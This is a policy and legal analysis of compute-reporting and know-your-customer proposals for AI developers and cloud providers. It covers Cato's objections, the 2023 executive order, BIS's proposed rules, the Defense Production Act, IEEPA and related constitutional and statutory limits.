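In 2026, the Cato Institute published a broad case against know-your-customer (KYC) rules for AI. Its main example is an AI lab that must monitor customers who do cybersecurity work, but Cato expects demands for such rules "across the AI tech stack", which would include cloud providers.

One objection is that nobody can draw a clear line around risky work. A security tester at a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang might type exactly the same request, and the criminal would lie if the lab asked what it was for. A lab that faced penalties for missing a dangerous customer would report every doubtful one, and officials would get many reports, most of them useless.

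Cato also expects evasion to be easier than in banking. A customer could spread the work among several accounts or providers, or run a public model on its own hardware. A lab's records of honest customers' security work could show a thief which systems had weaknesses, and researchers who knew the lab was logging their questions might stop asking them or switch to foreign tools. Cato would first try heavier penalties for crimes and more money for investigators, but it accepts KYC checks when a lab gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

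### Where Cato's figures come from

Cato argues that bank reporting has achieved little, citing $59 billion a year in compliance costs, 28 million reports and only 275 IRS investigations. The numbers come from Anthony (2026), *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*.

The $59 billion comes from Forrester's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023*, which was commissioned by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a seller of compliance products. Forrester surveyed 160 managers in the United States and Canada, then multiplied the average cost they reported in each country by the number of financial institutions there. The total covers all financial crime compliance, including sanctions checks, not only compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act. Every institution surveyed had at least 100 employees, and 62% had at least $10 billion in assets. Unless Forrester corrected for size, the total is probably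 too high. Anthony thinks it is too low, because it leaves out the business that banks turn away to avoid compliance costs.

Reports account for only part of the cost of compliance. GAO, the audit office of Congress, studied 11 banks and found that reporting made up 28% of their average cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, while verifying customers' identities made up 29%. A cloud scheme with very few reports could still be expensive if it required elaborate identity checks.

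The count of reports is more reliable. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 28.7 million filings, including 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. About 1.8 million of the filings were declarations by people and companies about their own foreign accounts, although Anthony's testimony suggests that all of them were reports by banks on their customers.

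The figure of 275 investigations is an estimate. Anthony had no count of the investigations that the IRS's criminal branch opened in 2025, so he used the average for earlier years, 2,631. FinCEN reports that 11.7% of the branch's investigations began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and that 89.3% of those began with a suspicious activity report. Multiplying the three numbers gives 275. Including investigations that began with a cash report or another filing would raise the total to about 308.

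More importantly, the figure covers one agency and one use of the reports. FinCEN says 464 agencies can use its search tool, and users searched the data 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" the reports, and 15.1% of its active international terrorism investigations were linked to one. In nearly 89% of IRS criminal investigations, the main suspect was already the subject of at least one filing. None of these figures shows that the reports were necessary, since investigators might have caught the same people without them. FinCEN also doesn't say how many FBI investigations began with a report.

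Anthony argues that the right number to count is how many investigations began with a report. The main reason for making banks report is that crimes would otherwise go unnoticed. If the reports mostly help investigators who already have a suspect, those investigators could seek a warrant for the records instead.

This is a strong argument, but a warrant has to go to a particular bank, and investigators may not know which one a suspect uses. A smaller programme helps by letting agencies ask financial institutions about suspects through FinCEN. In fiscal year 2025, agencies asked about 6,883 suspects and received 64,259 positive responses. A similar system for compute could require providers to keep verified records and search them whenever the government named a suspect. It would produce far fewer reports on innocent customers than a standing duty to report, but it couldn't alert the government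 to someone it had never heard of.

### Few customers, already metered

Cato's complaint about the volume of reports applies much less to Egan and Heim's scheme, which they expect to affect only a small number of customers at a small number of large providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they could apply the threshold without looking at anyone's code or data. Allison and Triolo add that providers routinely collect names, addresses and other basic details. But providers would largely have to take a customer's word for how it trains or tests its model.

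The reply that providers would have few customers to check works only with a high threshold. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. Reaching 10^23 operations, the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models, would take about 70,000 chip-hours and cost about $210,000. Many companies and universities could place an order of that size. The provider would still have usage records, but it would have to check many more customers, most of them harmless, and a dishonest customer could more easily split the work among providers. Egan and Heim's scheme avoids the worst problems of bank reporting largely because it leaves out small projects.

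### The law on reporting identity and usage

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements that banks keep records and report large cash transactions. The Court didn't decide whether depositors could object to the cash reports, because the depositors who sued hadn't shown that they made such transactions.

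Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that a customer has no Fourth Amendment interest in the records his bank keeps, because he has revealed the information to the bank. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) quotes a broad statement of the doctrine from *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which applied it to the telephone numbers a person dials.

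Under these decisions, a cloud customer would have trouble objecting to a report of its name, payment details and chip-hours. The customer gives the provider its name and payment details, and the provider already measures chip-hours to bill the customer.

The threshold still matters to whether a reporting rule is constitutional. Anthony's testimony stresses that the Court in *Shultz* considered $10,000 an "abnormally large" transaction, and that two justices in the majority warned that much wider reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions. In 2025 FinCEN lowered the threshold to $200 for some businesses near the Mexican border. One business expected its reports to rise from nine a week to 50,000, and a federal court in Texas found that the order likely violated the Fourth Amendment. FinCEN has since used a threshold of $1,000, most recently in an order that runs until March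 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. A compute threshold meant for the largest training runs resembles the original $10,000 rule, but one low enough to cover small biological models would be harder to defend.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is probably a greater obstacle. It applies to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, which seems to describe most cloud providers. These companies may not knowingly give the government a customer's records, even those that reveal no content, unless the act allows it. With a subpoena, officials can get a customer's name, address, means of payment, session times and type of service. For more detailed records, they generally need a warrant or a court order based on specific facts about a criminal investigation. A standing duty to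 report every customer who fits a profile would make providers hand over records without a subpoena or a judge's approval.

The Stored Communications Act allows disclosure if the customer consents, so providers could put consent in their contracts, but a court might not accept that consent if the government had ordered providers to demand it. Banks don't have this problem, because the 1978 federal financial privacy law permits any report that another federal law or rule requires. The Stored Communications Act has no such general exception, though it has one for reports of child sexual abuse material. Egan and Heim would base their scheme on an executive order, which can't override a statute. The safest course would be for Congress to add an exception for compute reports.

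### The law on reporting what a customer computes

The third-party doctrine helps the government much less when it wants to know what a customer is computing. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police carry out a search when they get days or months of a person's location records from a phone company, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The Court did not overrule *Miller*. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, it applied the same reasoning to a short period of location data held by Google.

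Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as a two-part test of whether the data are highly sensitive and whether the customer shared them so that the company could see or use them. A cloud customer shares its payment details for the provider to use, but it doesn't upload its code and training data for the provider to study. If the government required providers to inspect this material and report what they found, a court could well treat the providers as government agents and the inspection as a search.

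That outcome isn't certain, because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* were about people's movements, and a court might consider a company's training run less private. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* expects *Chatrie* to give businesses, too, stronger grounds to resist broad demands for digital records.

The Stored Communications Act also protects the contents of communications that a customer sends to a provider for storage or processing, if the provider isn't allowed to look at them for other purposes. In practice, officials normally get a warrant before obtaining these contents. It's less clear whether a model's weights, or a set of protein sequences, would count as the contents of a communication.

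A duty to describe a customer's work could also violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts generally accept duties to report plain business facts, so requiring a customer's name and number of chip-hours should cause little difficulty. They are more suspicious when the government demands an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws on these grounds. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, and the other required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful material.

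A rule requiring a cloud provider to say whether a customer's model could substantially help a non-expert build a weapon would also demand an opinion on a question that specialists dispute. A court might uphold the rule because the government would have a very strong interest in preventing such weapons. A narrower question, such as whether the training data include genetic sequences, would be easier to defend. The government could ask the customer directly, which would avoid the Stored Communications Act and any search of the servers, but a customer with something to hide could falsely answer no.

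## The 2023 US executive order and the quarterly reports it proposed

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters. No other American measure has tied compute reporting so closely to CBRN weapons, although almost nobody who rents chips would have had to report. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out one survey under the order and proposed quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order before BIS had made the rule final.

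### What the order required

Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) created two duties. The first applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. They had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attackers. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what they had done in response.

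The National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce Department agency, was supposed to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any test results on four subjects. One was whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. The others were finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons were not on the list, even though the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model names all three.

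This interim duty covered only tests that "the company has conducted". A careful company might therefore have had to report alarming results about its model's biological risks, while a company that had never tested for them had nothing to report.

The second duty applied to any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential "large-scale computing cluster". The owner had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The order did not require the owner to name the people using the cluster.

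Section 4.2(b) left the thresholds to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. In the meantime, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training used mainly biological sequence data. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach that speed.

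### Why biology had a lower threshold

Section 4.2 gives no reason for setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower than the general one. The most likely reason is that biological AI models are much smaller. Most of the compute behind a chatbot goes into learning language, computer code and many other subjects, whereas a model of proteins or DNA can use nearly all of its compute for biology. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $210,000 and 10^26 cost about $210 million. Hardly anyone was spending $210 million to train a biological model in 2023, so the general threshold alone would have missed nearly all biological models.

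The drafters were also especially worried about biology. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the order mentions biological weapons in its provisions on testing, reporting and security reviews of federal data. The order set no separate threshold for chemistry, so the developer of a model trained mainly on the structures of chemical compounds would have had to report it only if training used more than 10^26 operations, however much the model might have helped someone make a chemical weapon.

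The biological figure was probably a placeholder. Elsewhere, the order required the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on which types of AI model might present CBRN risks, and the Secretary of Defense to commission a National Academies study on AI and biosecurity that included models trained on biological data. The drafters therefore chose the number before they had the research that might have justified it. That is defensible for a temporary rule, because a threshold that is too low mostly creates unnecessary paperwork, and officials would have learned from the reports what people were building.

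The wording would have caused trouble in a permanent rule, though. The order didn't specify what percentage of the training data counted as "primarily", so it's unclear whether a model trained on equal amounts of text and protein sequences would qualify. It's also unclear whether the order covered a model trained mostly on the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which are biological data but not sequences.

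### From a survey to quarterly reports

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. BIS must keep such answers confidential in most circumstances, so outsiders can't use them to judge the quality of the reports. A survey sent to selected companies also doesn't reach developers that officials don't know about.

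On September 11, 2024, BIS published a proposed rule to close that gap (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have added a section 702.7 to BIS's regulations on industrial surveys, requiring developers and cluster owners to report without being asked. It would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. A foreign company renting chips in Virginia would not have been covered unless it worked through an American subsidiary. A separate provision of the order addressed foreign cloud customers.

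A covered person would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, was acquiring a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to reply to any request for clarification, although it could have asked for longer. After filing a notice, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters in a row.

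BIS's questions had to cover the same subjects as the order: training activities, control of the weights, security and red-team results. They could also cover any other information about a model's safety or risks to national security. BIS said in the preamble that it wanted results on biological weapons and non-state actors, repeating the order's list. The proposed regulation itself refers only to "relevant" red-team testing. It mentions CBRN weapons only once, in the definition of a dual-use foundation model. BIS could have asked for red-team results on chemical or nuclear weapons, but the text didn't require it to, and it didn't require companies to run new tests.

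The proposed BIS rule borrows the broad definition of "knowledge" in the export regulations, but the word appears in none of its requirements. A cloud provider that had to report its customers' dangerous work would need a standard like that, because it would rarely be certain what they were doing. The BIS rule didn't need one because it covered only people's own activities, which they would normally know about.

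BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. It expected between zero and 15 companies to be over the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". With 15 companies, each would have spent about 330 hours a year on its reports. That's little work for a company able to pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

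### What BIS changed

The proposed rule kept the general threshold but changed several other parts of the test.

| | 2023 order (interim) | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to "a separate survey" |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
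| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |

The text of section 702.7 omits the biological threshold. In the preamble, BIS mentioned the figure of 10^23 and wrote that it would deal with these models in a separate survey, but it didn't explain why. One possible reason is the effect on small organizations. BIS had to certify that the rule wouldn't have a significant impact on a substantial number of them, and it argued that only large companies had enough computing power to qualify. A threshold within reach of a university laboratory would have made that argument much harder, since the rule's definition of a company expressly allows for academic institutions and research centres.

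Neither document would have been well suited to a lone individual training a biological model. A wealthy individual could reach the order's threshold, but the order placed the developer's duty on companies. The proposed rule covered individuals but set a threshold that none was likely to reach.

BIS also changed what the general threshold measured. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which suggests adding up all the training behind a model, while the proposed rule covered individual training runs above that size. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company continues the training with another 2 × 10^25, the finished model exceeds the order's threshold, but neither company's run exceeds the proposed rule's threshold.

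The same change would have exempted people who make small adjustments to other people's models. Under the order, someone who slightly adapted a public model already over the threshold might have had to report it. The proposed rule counted such fine-tuning as training, but required a report only if the fine-tuning itself used more than 10^26 operations. This was sensible for most researchers and small companies, but it would also have exempted anyone who used fine-tuning below that threshold to remove a model's safeguards.

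BIS narrowed the cluster test by setting the connection speed at 300 gigabits per second, probably to leave out general-purpose facilities. Many ordinary data centres had connections of 100 gigabits per second by 2024, while new AI clusters often used 400. BIS also broadened the test by removing the single-site condition, so machines in several buildings could count as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough. The regulation still refers to "data center networking", however, and a company might have argued that the term doesn't cover a cable between two cities. "Without sparsity" excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip some of the numbers.

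### Where a cloud customer stood

The rule would have required a cloud provider with a large enough cluster to report the cluster's location and capacity, but not to list its customers. A company carrying out a training run above the threshold would have had to report it, whether the company owned or rented the chips. Any other American customer could have rented as many chips as it liked without either the customer or the provider reporting the work, unless the customer's share of the machines itself counted as a cluster.

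That exception is uncertain because the rule applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and BIS didn't define possession. A customer with exclusive use of 100,000 chips for a year might well possess them in the ordinary sense, in which case both the customer and the provider would have had to report the same machines.

BIS could have checked developers' and providers' reports against each other. If a provider reported a huge new cluster and no developer reported a training run, BIS could have asked what the cluster was for. This check would not have worked for biological models near the order's threshold of 10^23 operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, about 290 chips could complete that many operations in ten days, and a provider's report on a cluster of 100,000 chips would not reveal such a small job.

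The red-team results were more useful than the compute figures as a warning about models that could help non-experts, because no other part of the report described what a model could help someone do. The compute threshold mainly determined which companies had to supply those results.

### The Defense Production Act

The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 to organize industry for the Korean War. The act's best-known power lets the president make companies give priority to government contracts. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. § 4555) lets the president "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" obtain information and require reports from any person, as needed to administer or enforce the act. It expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose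 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey industry.

BIS may not publish what companies tell it under section 705 unless the president determines that keeping the information secret would be "contrary to the national defense". This secrecy is useful for biological tests, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. But it prevents outside scientists from checking whether the tests were any good.

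The maximum fine for refusing to supply information is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and a wilful refusal can also lead to up to a year in prison. The fine alone would hardly deter a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but an executive would probably worry more about prison.

This arrangement avoids conflict with the Stored Communications Act, because the Act does not stop a developer from reporting on its own models or an owner from reporting its own machines. It is harder to tell whether Congress meant section 705 to cover such reports.

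### Can an industrial survey ask about weapons?

The statute's wording favours the government. Section 705 mentions both regulations and reports, applies to any person, and lets the president decide what is "necessary or appropriate". Industry studies are only one example of what the power includes. The act's definition of national defence covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes that Congress has broadened the definition over the years, and with it the purposes for which presidents can use the act.

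BIS argued in the preamble that the armed forces and their suppliers would need these models, for instance in aircraft, signals intelligence and cyber defence, so officials had to know how many companies were building them, whether the models were reliable, and whether attackers could steal or disable them. On biological weapons, it argued that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use the models against the United States, and that test results would help officials decide whether to invest in defences.

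The case against begins with the same sentence of section 705, which allows reports that help to administer or enforce *the act*. Most of the act is about getting industry to produce what the country needs, and a report on whether a chatbot could help a terrorist has little to do with production. BIS connected the two by suggesting that the results might lead the government to invest in safer AI or in countermeasures, but that reasoning could justify requiring reports on almost any danger. Grabow (2026) makes a similar complaint about the act as a whole in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute. He argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the idea of national defence to turn the act into a general tool of economic intervention.

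The reports would also have been unusual in form. BIS planned to use an existing approval for its industrial surveys, most of which ask about things like employment, supply chains, finances and production. Some surveys include a few non-standard questions, but the proposed rule would have made safety questions central and repeated them every quarter with no end date. Courts also now defer less to agencies, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading.

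The objection seems strongest for the red-team results and weakest for the cluster reports. The number, location and capacity of the country's largest computing clusters are plainly facts about its industrial base, and the training plans of the companies using them probably are too. Test results on biological weapons are further from the act's purpose, although the reference to homeland security gives the government a respectable argument. A court might also hesitate to strike down a rule that affected at most 15 rich companies and did not require them to get permission to train a model.

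A rule for small biological models would have been harder to defend as an industrial survey, because many developers would have been academic laboratories with no connection to defence production. But the definition includes stockpiling, so the government could have argued that such models were covered because they might help design vaccines or drugs for a national stockpile. No court had ruled on these questions when Trump revoked the order.

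### After the revocation

BIS accepted public comments on the proposed rule until October 11, 2024. It asked in particular how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the sensitive information, and whether its thresholds were right. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 and the 2012 delegation in place. A later administration could in principle send out a similar survey without new powers from Congress, as long as the DPA is in force.

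The Trump administration has since relied on voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models for risks, including biosecurity and chemical threats, during training and after release, and to accept audits and outside evaluations. The accord covers some of the same topics as the 2023 order's red-team reports, but a company that breaks its promise faces no fine under section 705.

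Compulsory reporting may return in another form. In October 2026 Trump set up a task force on AI and gave it 120 days to report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards. A report that someone had tried to get past a chatbot's biological safeguards would give officials more direct evidence of a non-expert attacker than any of the reports proposed in 2024.

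### The Defense Production Act since 2025

In February 2026 the administration threatened to use the DPA against an AI company for a different purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its technology or lose its government contract. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that officials warned they might also declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the DPA to use its products without its approval. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had ever used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

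Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). The Pentagon then excluded the company from its supply chain. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Because the case is about the blacklisting, it does not settle how much power the DPA gives the government over an AI company's business.

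The dispute affects how companies might view a reporting duty based on the DPA. BIS wrote in 2024 that it needed the reports partly so the government could ensure these models were available to the defence industry. A developer that described its newest model in a safety report would therefore also be telling the government what it could demand under the same act. That might make companies less frank, especially about models they considered too dangerous for some military uses.

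The DPA is also an unstable basis for a permanent duty, because most of it expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, but the act lapsed from October to November 2025. The survey power is not among the provisions that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as exempt from expiry. If BIS's rule had been in force, the agency would have had no power to require the notices due on October 15.

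Congress then renewed the act until January 30, 2026, and later until September 30. A stopgap funding law signed in early September extended it again, to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26* reports that Representative Joe Courtney expects Congress to extend the stopgap funding into March. The DPA would need its own extension, in that law or another.

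The House is considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026. The bill would keep the Defense Production Act in force until September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to supply information to $100,000. It would also add preparing for public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which would strengthen the case for using section 705 to ask about biological models.

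But the same bill would forbid the president from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal information, which it defines as information whose loss or disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. Reports on models and clusters could mostly omit such information, but a scheme like Egan and Heim's relies on personal details about a customer's owners and would probably need a different statute.

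## The 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

The quarterly reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have covered only Americans and people in the United States. A separate BIS proposal, published eight months earlier, on January 29, 2024, would have covered foreign companies renting American chips from abroad. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, much as banks do, and to report any who trained a sufficiently large AI model.

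The proposal began as a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to steal data or spy on companies, then moved to new servers before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not have known who their customers were. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) of the 2023 AI order added the training report and extended the checks to foreign resellers. BIS combined the requirements of both orders in one proposed rule.

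### Who would have to check identities

The duty would apply to any "U.S. person" that offers infrastructure as a service, including American resellers. BIS interpreted "infrastructure as a service" broadly enough to include proxy services and content delivery networks. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher number includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

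Each provider would write its own customer identification program, suited to its size and risks. It would have to form a "reasonable belief" about the true identity of each foreign customer and of its foreign beneficial owners, using the same 25% ownership test as Egan and Heim's scheme. The provider could verify identities through documents, other methods or both. BIS did not require providers to collect national identification numbers, as banks must, because public comments persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. Providers would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

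A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone. In the preamble, BIS wrote that providers would collect the same basic details from all prospective customers, although the proposed regulation requires the full list only for foreigners. Once the provider had established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were U.S. persons, the rule would no longer apply to that account. It would still apply to an American company with a foreign owner holding 30%. Anyone located in the United States counts as a U.S. person, so a foreign student in Boston would be exempt.

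### One customer, from sign-up to report

Suppose Merapi Labs, an invented company in Singapore, opens an account with an American provider. It gives its business name, address, country of incorporation, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the places where it will use the service. It also names its founder, who owns 60%, and an investor who owns 30%. It does not have to name a second investor, who owns 10% and has no real control. The provider checks the company's registration and the two named owners' passports before opening the account, and it records the internet addresses from which Merapi manages its servers.

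Every year the provider certifies its identification program to the Commerce Department and submits its total number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers and details of any foreign accounts it has failed to verify. Merapi has passed the checks, so at this stage the department receives a total that includes Merapi but doesn't learn its name.

On March 1 of the following year, Merapi signs a contract to rent 100,000 chips for 30 days to train a large language model. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, the contract covers slightly more than 10^26 operations and costs about $216 million. If the model meets BIS's technical conditions, the provider must report the deal within 15 days, by March 16.

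The report would repeat Merapi's identifying details and add an estimate of the operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the model of chip. It would also describe how the weights will be protected and list any serious security breaches in the past four years. The text is unclear on whether these last items concern the provider's security or Merapi's. BIS estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems too low if the provider has to ask its customer for four years of breach history.

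Merapi could start training on March 2, since the rule has no waiting period and the training doesn't need BIS's approval. BIS could ask for more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have another 15 days to answer. The government might ask about biology only at that point, because the standard report doesn't cover the model's purpose, training data or capabilities.

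A provider would have to report only deals it had "knowledge" of, a term the proposed rule takes from the export regulations. A deal could also become reportable after it was made. In one of BIS's examples, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client. The model seems to fall outside the rule at first, but the company finds during training that the model will meet the rule's conditions.

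If Merapi had rented the chips from a reseller in Malaysia, the reseller would have had to verify Merapi's identity under its own program. It would have sent its report to the American provider by March 16, and the provider would have passed it to Commerce by March 31. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix problems with its identity checks would have had 30 days to end the relationship. American officials have little direct power over a Malaysian company, so BIS planned to make the American provider enforce the rule.

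The penalties are much heavier than the $10,000 fine that enforces the developers' reporting duty. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For Merapi's contract, the maximum would be about $432 million. A wilful violation could also bring a $1 million fine and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### Cutting off a customer or a country

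The rule would also let the Secretary of Commerce impose "special measures" that bar providers from serving certain customers or set conditions on the service. A measure could apply to a foreign person who had repeatedly used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity or resold them to people who did. It could also apply to everyone in a foreign country where a significant number of people were doing either.

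Before imposing a measure, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and consider the harm to American providers and legitimate customers. The measure would expire after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. The proposal is inconsistent about when a measure would begin. According to the preamble, a decision would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the regulation providers would not have to act for at least 180 days. A ban with six months' notice would do little to stop hackers who change servers within days, although a provider could choose to close their accounts sooner.

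Both special measures require evidence of malicious cyber activity, which the rule defines as unauthorized attempts to compromise computers, networks or the information on them. The Secretary therefore couldn't use either measure against Merapi just because its model might help someone make a biological weapon.

### Weapons in the definition, hacking in the trigger

The same problem affects the training report. The rule includes the full definition of a dual-use foundation model, with its clause about non-experts and CBRN weapons, but the training report covers only large AI models that might be useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Such a model must meet the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or have other "technical parameters of concern". It must also have capabilities that could help with tasks such as finding software flaws or tricking people into giving up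 passwords. The rule therefore doesn't require a training report for a model that could help a beginner make a CBRN weapon but couldn't help a hacker.

BIS would have set the precise technical conditions later in separate interpretive rules. Until then, the 2023 order's test for these reports was more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. The order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, applied only to reports from developers.

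The gap matters for biological AI models but makes little difference for large general models, because a chatbot that can give useful advice on virology can almost certainly also write a convincing fraudulent email. Suppose Merapi spends $630,000 to train a protein model with 3 × 10^23 operations. The provider will have verified Merapi's identity, but it has no reason to file a training report, even if it knows what the model is for.

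The rule might have covered some people who remove the safeguards from a public model. It defines training as any process by which a model learns from data, with no minimum amount of compute. A foreign customer who fine-tuned a model that already met the technical conditions could therefore arguably be "training" a large model, even if the fine-tuning cost only a few hundred dollars. BIS's September proposal ruled out this reading for American developers by counting the operations in each run. But the provider would have to know about the fine-tuning, and it would learn very little from a small order with no description attached.

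The rule would not cover an American planning an attack. Nor would it cover a foreigner who only asked a chatbot for help, because they wouldn't be the cloud provider's customer. A foreign novice who rented a single processor to run a public model would have to prove their identity. Nobody would report them for running the model, but if the police later became suspicious for another reason, such as an unusual order for laboratory supplies, they could ask the provider for a verified name. For biological weapons, these identity records might well be more useful than the training reports.

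### Why the rule is limited to foreigners and hacking

Both limits come largely from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The act lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mostly from abroad. The transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. A foreign customer's contract for servers meets that requirement, but an American's contract with an American provider doesn't. The act also expressly lets the president require records and reports about those transactions.

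President Barack Obama declared the emergency, which concerns hacking, in Executive Order 13694 of April 2015. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) cite it as the basis for the AI order's use of IEEPA. Another order relied on it in January 2025, according to the White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The president has to renew an emergency every year, so a final rule would depend on this one still being in force. A reporting trigger based only on biological weapons would have little connection with an emergency about hacking.

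The emergency that President Bill Clinton declared in 1994 over the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would fit much better. Later presidents have repeatedly renewed it, and since 2005 the government has used it to freeze the property of people and companies it identifies as weapons proliferators. American cloud providers may not do business with them. A president could probably use the same emergency to make providers report foreign customers whose AI work might help someone build such a weapon. The rule would then no longer be limited to hacking, though it still couldn't cover Americans.

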